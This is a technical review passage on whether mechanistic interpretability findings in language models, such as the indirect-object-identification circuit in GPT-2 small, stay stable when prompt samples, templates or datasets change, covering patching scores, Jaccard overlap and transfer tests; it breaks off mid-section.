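# How stable are mechanistic interpretability findings when prompts and datasets change?

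## What is a mechanistic finding, and what would make it stable?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. It is usually compared to reverse engineering, in which a programmer works out the steps a compiled program performs without having its source code. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines the field broadly to include all research that describes a model's internals.

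A mechanistic finding is a claim about which internal parts or directions of a model produce or represent something. For example, it might be that a couple of dozen components let a model choose the right name at the end of a sentence, or that true and false statements produce different patterns in a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers usually reach these claims by studying a narrow set of prompts, often sentences that a script generates from a few fixed patterns. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that results from this technique, the field's main experimental method, hold for the prompts in the experiment but support no conclusion about behaviour on other kinds of prompts. A finding is stable to the extent that it still holds when the prompts change.

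### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 3.5 makes one token about 33 times as likely as the other.

Most language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence. A series of layers then adds to the stream, using two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives a weight to each position up to the current one and copies a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. An MLP block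 works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there.

Every component adds its output to the same stream, where any later component can read it. An edge is the path by which one component's output reaches another. GPT-2 small, which is tiny by present standards, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in it.

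### Indirect object identification

Much of the evidence on stability comes from one small task in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

The prompts came from 15 templates, which are sentences with slots to fill. A script filled the slots with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a short list of common words. Each template had two versions, one for each order of the names. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The gap between the two logits, called the logit difference, averaged 3.56.

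A person could solve the task by finding the names, dropping the repeated one, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small implement this procedure. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. The remaining heads have supporting roles.

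Researchers still use the task, partly because its names, places, objects and template vary in a controlled way. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives this reason for choosing it. The task also suits studies of stability, because an experimenter can change one of these elements and hold the others fixed.

### Patching one pair of prompts

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on another prompt and measures the change in output. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, demonstrates it on IOI prompts. The procedure for one pair of prompts and one head is as follows.

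1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and save all activations. The logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 3.337.
2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, identical except that the second "John" is now "Mary". The right answer has flipped, and "Mary" minus "John" is now −3.202.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen head, overwrite the head's output with the value from the clean run, and let everything after it recompute.
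4. Read off "Mary" minus "John" once more and see how far it has moved back towards 3.337.

A simple formula puts the result on a common scale:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The denominator for this pair is 3.337 + 3.202 = 6.539. Suppose the patch raised the difference from −3.202 to −1.24, an invented figure. The recovery would be 1.962 / 6.539, or 0.30. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour, and a negative value means it moved the difference further from its clean value. The experimenter then repeats the third and fourth steps for each of the other 143 heads.

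In the TransformerLens results, which average over eight prompts, a handful of heads account for most of the effect, and they largely match the heads that Wang and colleagues had found by more laborious methods. Wang and colleagues also overwrote the outputs of the four S-Inhibition Heads together, using activations from prompts in which the two names had swapped roles. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favoured the right one.

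Patching can only detect components whose activations differ between the two runs, as Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* for a nearly identical pair of prompts. Some part of the model must recognise that a name should come next, but both prompts call for a name, so the experiment can't detect that part. A patching result therefore depends on the choice of prompts, even when it comes from a single pair.

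### From scores to a circuit

Results from a single pair are also noisy. Nanda notes that GPT-2 small has a baseline bias of about one logit toward "John" over "Mary", which is roughly a third of the whole effect. Other pairs of names will have their own quirks. Researchers therefore average the score for each component or edge over many pairs.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats an edge's score as an estimate from a sample. If S(e, x, x′) is the effect of patching edge e on clean prompt x with corrupted prompt x′, the quantity of interest is the mean of S over every pair that the generator could produce. The researcher only has the mean over the n pairs in the dataset, so the score has sampling error.

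Researchers then apply a cutoff to decide which components and edges to keep. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. Other researchers keep every edge above a threshold, or the top n edges. The result is a circuit, a small set of components and edges said to produce the behaviour. Because the cutoff turns a graded score into a yes or no, small changes in score can change which edges are included. With a threshold of 0.050, for example, a slightly different set of prompts could remove an edge that scored 0.051 and add one that scored 0.049.

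Patching thousands of edges one at a time is slow, so many studies use attribution patching. It scores each edge by multiplying the difference between its clean and corrupted activations by a gradient, the rate at which the output changes with small changes in that activation. The basic version, EAP, scores all edges for a pair of inputs with only two forward passes and one backward pass. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs.

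Researchers usually judge the resulting circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when it runs on its own. To measure this, Hanna and colleagues keep the circuit's edges as they are and set all the others to their corrupted values. If the full model scores b on clean prompts and b′ on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores m, then faithfulness is (m − b′) / (b − b′). On their IOI prompts, b was 3.80 and b′ was 0.03. The corrupted score is near zero rather than near −3 because they replaced the second "John" with a third name, which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. A circuit that scored 3.24 would have a faithfulness of 0.85, the level they aimed for.

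### Probes and attributions

Probes, like circuits, are a form of mechanistic finding. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used probes to study how LLaMA-2 represents truth. To train such a probe, a researcher feeds the model statements labeled true or false, records the activations and fits a classifier that separates the two.

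A common measure of a probe's success is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.5 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average. AUC depends only on the ranking, so it would not change if a new prompt format raised every score by the same amount, but a detector with a fixed threshold would start to raise more false alarms.

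A high AUC does not show what the probe has learned, either. If all the true statements in the training data were short and all the false ones long, the probe could do well using length alone. Length would then be a confounder, a feature that varies with the label and that the probe can learn in its place.

An attribution divides responsibility for an output among the parts of the input. For example, a model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". One standard method scores the token "keys" by multiplying the difference between the encodings of "keys" and "key" by the gradient of the model's preference for "are" over "is". Attribution patching uses the same calculation for internal edges instead of input tokens.

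### What can change

The prompts behind a finding can change in several ways, and IOI has an example of each.

| Change | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New sample | Only the random draw; the generator stays the same | Another 1,000 prompts from the same templates and word lists |
| New template | The sentence pattern | "While Mary and John were working at the office, John gave a drink to" |
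| New names or words | The contents of the slots | Rare first names in place of common ones |
| Shifted token positions | Where the relevant tokens sit | A longer opening that pushes both names further along |
| New distribution | The kind of text | Prompts in which both names occur twice |

In practice, these changes often occur together. A new template nearly always changes the positions of the names. A rare name may take up two or three tokens where "John" takes one, which shifts everything after it. Researchers who want to change only the names have to check for this. An easy substitute for collecting a new sample is the bootstrap, in which the researcher resamples the dataset many times with replacement and measures how much the result varies.

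Some of these changes don't affect a mechanism. Wang and colleagues lengthened the opening of their prompts while keeping the distance between the two mentions of "John" the same, then patched the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs from these prompts into the ordinary ones. The logit difference went from 3.56 to 3.57. The position signal these heads carry thus seems to depend on the distance between the two mentions, not on their absolute positions in the text.

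Other changes alter the model's behaviour. If the sentence "Mary had a good day" comes between the trip to the store and John's gift, both names occur twice, so ruling out the repeated name no longer identifies the right one. On such prompts, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with under 1% on the original set. A circuit that describes the model well should reproduce these errors rather than always choose the right name.

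Changing the prompts is different from changing the analyst's settings, which include the choice of corrupted prompt, the direction of patching (clean to corrupted or the reverse), the output measure, the method for estimating scores and the score cutoff. These settings matter a good deal. For example, Zhang and Nanda found that two ways of corrupting the same IOI prompts pick out different sets of heads. The corrupted prompt is a borderline case because it is text that the analyst chooses, but it makes most sense to group it with the settings. Retraining the model is a third kind of change. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* reports that attention heads in the middle layers vary most between training runs that differ only in their random starting point.

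If changing only the prompts, with the same model and settings, produces a different circuit, the model may be computing the answer differently on the new prompts, or the method may be describing the same computation differently. Only the first would be a discovery about the model, and the circuit diagrams alone are not enough to show which happened.

### Structural and functional stability

A finding is structurally stable if repeating the whole discovery procedure on new prompts turns up the same components or edges. It is functionally stable if it still predicts or reproduces the model's behaviour after the prompts change. A transfer test checks this by evaluating the original circuit or probe, unchanged, on a kind of prompt it was not derived from.

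Function and structure can each be stable without the other. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found stable function without stable structure. They searched for circuits on a copying task, using common tokens for some searches and rare tokens for others. The circuits differed, but they worked about as well on each other's tokens, and in every model but the smallest a shared core recovered at least 99% of the performance. Redundancy in the model could explain this. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because backup heads took over. When several parts can do the same work, repeated searches may return different sets of parts.

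A circuit can also contain nearly all the right components and still reproduce none of the model's performance on the task. Hanna and colleagues took the circuits that EAP finds for IOI and picked the smallest one that contained at least 90% of the components in the circuit of Wang and colleagues. Its faithfulness was 0%. This compares two methods rather than two sets of prompts, but the same lesson applies when prompts change. The edges between components matter too, and some matter far more than others. On another task, subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues attribute a similar failure partly to one missing edge, from the input to the first MLP block.

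Functional stability can also concern a single measured effect. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested whether a Name Mover Head's effect on the output stays the same when an earlier S-Inhibition Head changes. The effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. When they repeated the test on 24 new prompts, the result stayed within the limits they had set in advance in all 8 templates. They still call the finding exploratory, partly because a comparison with control heads was unresolved.

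### Measuring overlap

For structural stability the usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If both circuits have k edges and share s of them, the total number of distinct edges is 2k − s, and so

J = s / (2k − s)

Solving for the shared fraction gives s/k = 2J / (1 + J). Two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 have J = 72/128, or 0.56. If they share 89, J = 89/111, or 0.80. In both cases the index is lower than the percentage of shared edges. Méloux and colleagues measured an average index of 0.561 between circuits from bootstrapped datasets, and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

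Two random selections of 100 edges from GPT-2 small's 32,491 would share about 0.3 of an edge on average, so chance overlap is negligible. A J of 0.56 is therefore strong evidence that the two searches are finding something in common, even though 28 of every 100 edges differ. J also depends on the circuits' relative sizes, so a 50-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 100-edge one scores only 0.5. It counts every edge equally, regardless of how much the circuit's performance depends on it.

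Jaccard values in the middle of the range are the least informative about function. Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuit for naming a capital's country with its circuit for naming a thing's category (diamonds are gems). The Jaccard index between the two circuits' components was 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The index is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted this difference.

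## How much does a circuit change when only the sample of prompts changes?

The mildest change to a set of prompts is a new sample. Méloux and colleagues repeated the search for circuits many times with different samples. When they bootstrapped a single dataset, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. When they generated new datasets instead, the index was 0.790, or about 88% of edges.

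### Repeating the search

Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG on the IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than tasks. In subject–verb agreement, the model continues a phrase like "The workers" with a verb that matches it in number. In Greater-Than, the model completes "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" and should choose two digits above 42. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a Meta model about ten times as large) and the version of Llama-3.2-1B that Meta tuned to follow instructions.

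For each combination, they made 100 bootstrap datasets, used each one to find a circuit, and compared the circuits in pairs. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. The circuit sizes below are for circuits found with the original datasets. There is no bootstrap result for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than.

| Task | Model | Edges in circuit | Mean Jaccard index | Circuit error |
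|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 20 | 0.67 | 11% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 0.39 | 66% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7 | 0.34 | 69% |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1 | 1.00 | 8% |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 26 | 0.66 | 80% |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 25 | 0.69 | 75% |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 21 | 0.42 | 21% |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16 | 0.33 | 21% |

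The GPT-2 circuits were more stable than the Llama circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest that circuit discovery may be harder and less stable in larger models. But the sizes of the circuits make this comparison difficult. GPT-2's perfect score on agreement comes from a circuit with one edge, and without that score the average over the table falls to 0.50. Llama's IOI circuits have only seven edges, so replacing three of them lowers the index to 4/10. Llama's agreement circuits are slightly larger than GPT-2's IOI circuit and about as stable. The evidence that larger models have less stable circuits therefore comes mainly from IOI.

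The error column shows that, on IOI and agreement, the Llama circuits disagree with the full model on at least about two thirds of prompts. Their instability is therefore little evidence about the model's mechanism, because they don't reproduce its behaviour. The Greater-Than results are more worrying because those circuits give the model's answer on 79% of prompts, yet the average index between pairs of them is only 0.33 or 0.42.

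It is odd that new datasets gave more stable circuits than the bootstrap did. The bootstrap is supposed to imitate the variation between fresh samples, so the two tests should give similar results. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the index was 0.39 under the bootstrap and 0.86 with new datasets, while the circuit error fell from 66% to 15%. A change that large in the error suggests that the prompts themselves were different. Méloux and colleagues took both a ready-made IOI dataset and a prompt generator from earlier work, and they may have used the first for the bootstrap and the second for the new datasets. If so, the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 partly reflects which prompts they started from. (Paraphrasing the prompts gave 0.799, almost the same as new datasets.)

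In a summary for lay readers, Méloux and colleagues write that two researchers studying the same model and task "could easily reach completely different conclusions". They are referring to changes in settings as well as data. The claim is too strong for resampling alone, since even at the lower average the circuits share most of their edges.

### How much one edge's effect varies

The sampling error in an edge's score depends on how much the edge's effect varies between prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small by patching edges individually on each input. They report the variation as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. The CV was about 0.5 for exact patching and often above 1 for the fast EAP estimates.

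The paper's main text attributes these numbers to IOI, but the figure's caption attributes them to Greater-Than. The caption is probably right, because the appendix describes its IOI measurement as a repeat of the Greater-Than experiment. The EAP scores also had the higher CV in that IOI measurement.

Exact patching always gives the same effect for the same pair of prompts, so a CV of 0.5 means that the model relies on an edge more for some prompts than for others. If the mean effect is 0.10, the effect on a typical prompt might be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15. EAP adds its own error because it uses a gradient to predict the result of a large change, and the model's response to large changes is not linear.

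Some high CVs are harmless. An edge whose mean effect is close to zero can have a very high CV because the calculation divides by that mean, and such an edge would rarely be included in a circuit anyway.

### From small errors to different circuits

Averaging over prompts reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. If the effects on individual prompts have standard deviation σ and mean μ, and the prompts are independent, then the average over n prompts has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Dividing by μ gives the typical error as a fraction of the score:

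relative error = CV / √n

With 100 prompts, the error is 10% of the score if the coefficient of variation (CV) is 1, and 5% if the CV is 0.5. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so reducing a 10% error to 1% takes 100 times as many prompts, or 10,000.

An error of 10% matters a lot when a researcher applies a cutoff, though it would hardly matter for a rough estimate of an edge's importance. Suppose a model has six edges with the true scores below, and the researcher keeps the top three. Each score has a CV of 1, and each dataset has 100 prompts.

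| Edge | True score | Score in sample 1 | Score in sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| E | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Every score in both samples is within 10% of its true value, but the first sample gives the circuit A, B, C and the second gives A, B, D. The circuits share two of their four distinct edges, so their Jaccard index is 0.50.

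C's true score exceeds D's by only 0.01, while the measured difference between them is typically off by about 0.07. If the errors are independent, D scores higher than C in 44% of samples. Two samples yield the same third edge only about a third of the time, which gives an average index of roughly 0.67. Even with 10,000 prompts, D would score higher than C in about 8% of samples.

Choosing C or D makes almost no difference to how much the circuit explains, at least if the scores are additive. The true scores total 2.31 with C and 2.30 with D. So overlap is lowest when many edges near the cutoff have similar scores, which is also when swapping one for another has the least effect on how much the circuit explains.

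The usual greedy search also drops edges that lead nowhere, which can enlarge the difference. Losing one edge can disconnect a whole branch, and the other edges on that branch then disappear even if their own scores haven't changed. Méloux and colleagues, who used this procedure, began with the 30 edges that had the largest absolute scores and added more, up to 2,000, until the selection contained a path from input to output. The dropped branches could help explain why their Jaccard values for GPT-2 small formed several clusters instead of spreading around one average, as if the search was switching between a few distinct circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several different circuits may satisfy the method equally well.

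If sampling error is the main problem, more data should make circuits more stable. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) tested this on vision transformers by repeatedly searching for the circuit that recognises a given class of image. Stability rose steadily with the number of samples.

### A different way to score edges

Collecting more prompts reduces the error in each score. Another approach is to change the formula so that it ranks edges better. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, June 2026) takes this approach and proposes a method called conductance-based EAP (CEAP).

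Both EAP-IG and CEAP move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K equal steps. Let a₀, a₁, …, a_K be the value of one activation at the successive points, and let g₀, g₁, … be the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation at the start of each step. In Wu and colleagues' notation, the integrated-gradients (IG) score behind EAP-IG is

IG = (a_K − a₀) / K × (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1})

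and the conductance score is

conductance = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

An edge's score is the sum of the scores of the many activations it carries. IG gives every gradient the same weight, as if the activation moved by an equal amount in each step, whereas conductance weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moved in that step. The two scores are identical if the activation moves by the same amount in every step.

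They can disagree even on a path with only two steps. Suppose the output is the sum of contributions from two edges, A and B. The output responds to A with a slope of 2 until A's activation reaches 1, and then A has no more effect. A's activation moves from 0 to 1 in the first step and from 1 to 4 in the second. The output responds to B with a constant slope of 1, and B's activation moves from 0 to 1.5 in the first step and from 1.5 to 3 in the second.

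- For edge A, IG is (4 − 0)/2 × (2 + 0) = 4, and conductance is 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2.
- For edge B, IG is (3 − 0)/2 × (1 + 1) = 3, and conductance is 1 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 3.

IG ranks A first, but conductance correctly ranks B first, since fixing B at its corrupted value would lower the output by 3 and fixing A would lower it by 2. IG overrates A because it applies the steep early slope to movement that took place after the response had gone flat. Using finer steps along the same path wouldn't correct this.

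Wu and colleagues prove more generally that when a function is a sum of separate branches, a branch's conductance equals the change in output it causes, so conductance always ranks the branches correctly. IG has no such guarantee. The result applies only partly to transformers, because components add their outputs to the residual stream but later layers transform the sum non-additively.

To test CEAP on resampling, Wu and colleagues started with about 10,000 prompts per task and drew four subsamples of 1,000. They found a circuit with each subsample and averaged the Jaccard index over the six pairs of circuits. They repeated this at a range of circuit sizes for IOI, agreement and Greater-Than in four models (GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B). CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much. The results are presented as curves with no average gain, so it is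 hard to say how much of the instability CEAP removes.

They also ran each template separately, because they found that different templates produce different circuits. This makes their test easier to pass than bootstrapping a mixed dataset, where each resample also shifts the proportions of the templates. Those shifts could explain some of the variation that Méloux and colleagues measured.

CEAP had no consistent advantage in faithfulness. On GPT-2 XL it reached good faithfulness with smaller circuits for nearly all the agreement templates, but the results for IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because both methods score edges while the whole model moves from the corrupted to the clean input, but testing a circuit holds all edges outside it at their corrupted values. The activations then follow a different path from the one that produced the scores,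 and the resulting error can outweigh any improvement in the formula.

### Faithfulness varies between prompts too

Faithfulness can also vary widely from one prompt to another. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness, which is how far a circuit's faithfulness is from the perfect value of 1. For one agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 when they allowed a larger circuit.

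They attribute most such extremes to dividing by the full model's effect, which is close to zero on some prompts. For example, suppose the clean cue shifts the full model's output by 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's shifts are 3.6 and 0.3. The circuit is off by 0.4 on the first prompt and by only 0.2 on the second. But its faithfulness is 0.9 on the first and 3.0 on the second, so its average unfaithfulness is 1.05, which makes the circuit look very poor. Adding up the shifts before dividing gives a faithfulness of 3.9/4.1, or 0.95.

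Wu and colleagues recommend the second calculation because it avoids false alarms from prompts on which the model hardly responds to the cue. But it also lets errors in opposite directions cancel, as they partly do here, so a good pooled score doesn't guarantee that the circuit works on each prompt.

### Dropping the unstable edges

Researchers can also use the bootstrap to decide which edges to keep. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) did this in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, for a competition built on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a standard set of tests for methods that find circuits. An edge's score is positive if the edge helps the model do the task and negative if it hinders the model. When they scored edges on ten different samples, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small changed sign on IOI, as did 6.5% of those in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

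Their filter resamples the dataset ten times, computes an interval around each edge's mean score and keeps the edge only if the whole interval lies on one side of a threshold. The benchmark then measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and summarises it in two ways. The first is the area under the faithfulness curve, which is larger when circuits perform the task more strongly. The second is the distance between the curve and 1, which is smaller when circuits match the model more closely.

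On the validation data, the filter increased the first measure by between 1% and 16% in all six combinations of model and task, but made the second measure worse in four of them. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, the distance from the model's behaviour rose from 0.025 to 0.285. The filter seems to favour edges that help with the task, and a circuit made of such edges can outperform the model it is supposed to describe. On the test data, Nikankin and colleagues combined the filter with a more thorough way of assembling the circuit, and the first measure improved in four of six cases.

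The filter is also less strict than it sounds. The spread of scores across bootstrap redraws already estimates the sampling error, but Nikankin and colleagues divide it by the square root of the number of redraws. With ten redraws, this makes the interval about a third of its proper width. More redraws would shrink it further, until almost any edge with a nonzero average passed. Nikankin and colleagues didn't measure whether the filtered circuits overlap more from sample to sample, so we don't know whether filtering makes the circuits' structure more stable.

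*Certified Circuits* (2026) directly targets structural stability in image classifiers. The method estimates how often each component would be selected if examples were randomly deleted from the dataset, and includes a component only if that probability passes a threshold. It abstains on borderline components. Across 40 repetitions on each of 100 image classes, the resulting circuits were highly stable. This is largely by design, since the method leaves out the components most likely to change, whether or not the model needs them.

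### A stable core or general turnover?

An average Jaccard index doesn't show whether the same edges appear in every run. For example, two procedures could each return circuits of about 100 edges and have an average index of about 0.56. The first always finds the same 72 edges and fills the remaining places with different ones in each run. The second draws from a pool of 139 edges, including each one independently with a probability of 72%. After ten runs, 72 edges would have appeared every time with the first procedure, but only about five with the second.

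In the first case, a researcher could trust the circuit's core and ignore the rest, but in the second, almost every edge is provisional.

Counting how often each edge appears across circuits would show whether they share a core. Méloux and colleagues did this for 330 circuits in GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, but they varied the method's settings along with the data. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges ever appeared in a circuit, 94 appeared in at least 30% of circuits, and a handful appeared in more than 80%. The circuits therefore all fell within a small part of the model and had a very small core in common. Resampling the prompts alone would probably leave a larger core.

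Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that circuits share a substantial core even when each is extracted from a single example. They extracted circuits for 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five models, and kept the top 10% of components each time. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit consisted of components that recurred in at least half of the examples, and an average of 38.5% consisted of components that appeared in all of them. When they repeated the analysis with individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, the median fell to 3.9%. Whole components may therefore recur while the finer parts within them change.

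The core was not specific to the task. Disabling a task's circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling other tasks' circuits did, and the circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. A set of components can therefore be stable because the model needs it for nearly everything, in which case we learn little about how the model solves a particular task by finding the set again.

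The edges that change between samples may still be important. *CIRCUS* (2026) compared circuits across 25 configurations of the method, using the same prompts throughout. Edges that appeared under all 25 had, on average, about 70 times the influence of edges that appeared under only one. But about 6,200 of the less stable edges together accounted for 45% of the total influence. If the same is true when prompts are resampled, a researcher who kept only the edges found in every sample would discard a good deal of what the model uses.

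The missing experiment for EAP-IG is to count how often each edge appears when only the prompts are resampled, and then to run the recurring edges by themselves. Makou and colleagues did this second step with the core shared by their common-token and rare-token circuits.

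## Does a circuit found on one prompt template explain the model on another?

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small transfers to other prompts. They kept the circuit of Wang and colleagues unchanged and ran it on prompts that repeat the indirect object. Their DoubleIO prompts add a remark such as "Mary was happy", so both names occur twice, much as in the harder prompts Wang and colleagues had given the full model. Their TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice.

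The right answer is still "Mary". But both names are repeated in DoubleIO prompts, so if the circuit drops the repeated name, as it supposedly does, it would have no name left to output. In TripleIO prompts, "Mary" occurs most often, so the circuit should favour "John" if it drops the most frequent name.

The table gives average logit differences over 200 prompts of each kind. Faithfulness here is simply the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

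| | Original IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

On the new prompts, the circuit performs better than the model it is meant to explain. In the model, the right name is about 33 times as likely as the wrong one on the original prompts, but only 8 times as likely on DoubleIO and 3 times on TripleIO. The circuit still favors the right name almost as strongly as before, so using it to predict the model's performance would lead to a large overestimate.

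### Why the circuit beats the model

The cause lies in how researchers run a circuit on its own. Nainani and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces everything outside the circuit with average activations. On a DoubleIO prompt, this has the following effect. (In a head's label, the first number is the layer.)

1. The original prompts repeat only "John". The circuit therefore includes the path from the second "John" to the Duplicate Token Heads, but not the corresponding paths from other words, which had little effect on those prompts.
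2. In the full model, the second "Mary" also sets off the Duplicate Token Heads. S-Inhibition Head 8.6 ends up dividing its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", so it pushes against both names.
3. In the circuit, mean ablation erases the signal from the second "Mary". Duplicate Token Head 3.0 now favours "John", and so do heads 5.5 and 5.9 further along.
4. Head 8.6 then gives the second "John" more than twice as much attention as the second "Mary", and steers the Name Mover Heads away from "John".

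The ablation leaves a route only from the second mention of the person who gives the object, and that person is always the wrong answer. The circuit therefore always suppresses the wrong name, however often the right one occurs. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after their label for the second mention of the subject. It can't happen on the original prompts because they have no second "Mary" for the ablation to block.

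S-Inhibition Heads 7.3 and 7.9 do not depend on the artefact. They attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why GPT-2 small still ranks the right name above the wrong one.

### The same heads with more inputs

Nainani and colleagues then looked for a circuit that describes the model on each variant. For DoubleIO, they restored ten edges that start from the second "Mary". The circuit's logit difference fell from 2.722 to 1.621, which is 0.77 times the model's. For TripleIO, they restored the same ten edges and ten more from the third "Mary", and the ratio was 0.79.

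Both new circuits contain all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original, so the Jaccard index for edges is 110/120 (0.92) for DoubleIO and 110/130 (0.85) for TripleIO. Both exceed the minimum of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues propose. The overlap is partly a result of building the new circuits on the original, but a separate patching search over all the model's heads also pointed to the original heads.

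This is why Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises "surprisingly well". They mean that the model reuses the same heads for the same jobs and only adds to their inputs. The evidence supports this structural claim, but the original circuit still failed to predict the model's behaviour, and the missing 8% of edges accounted for most of the failure. No search on the original prompts could have found those edges, because they carry information about a word that those prompts don't contain.

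The description of the procedure also needs a new step that selects which repeated name to suppress. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when the correct name comes first. Nainani and colleagues trace this partly to head 2.2, which attends mainly to whichever name appears first, but they leave the full explanation to later work.

Automated searches run from scratch on each template have mixed results. Wu and colleagues report different circuits for different templates, but *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does.

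### A circuit that mostly transfers

A newer circuit for subject–verb agreement has done much better on unfamiliar sentences. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues found it in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, using phrases like "The guard near the doctors" (*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, 2026). It consists of one attention head and 18 neurons in the MLP blocks. Ten of the neurons respond to a plural subject, the head carries that information to the end of the phrase, and the other eight neurons act there to raise or lower the scores of verb forms.

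Yao and colleagues don't run this circuit on its own. They leave the whole model in place and overwrite only the circuit's activations with those from the matching phrase, "The guards near the doctors". They then measure the agreement gap, the log-probability of the original verb form ("is") minus that of the other ("are"). If the gap is G on the original phrase, G* after the patch and G′ on the matching phrase, then

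sufficiency = (G − G*) / (G − G′)

On the original template, changing the subject moves the gap from 3.48 to −3.48, a change of 6.96. Patching the circuit moves it from 3.48 to −2.30, a change of 5.78, so the circuit's sufficiency is 5.78/6.96, or 83%. Yao and colleagues then altered the template in six ways.

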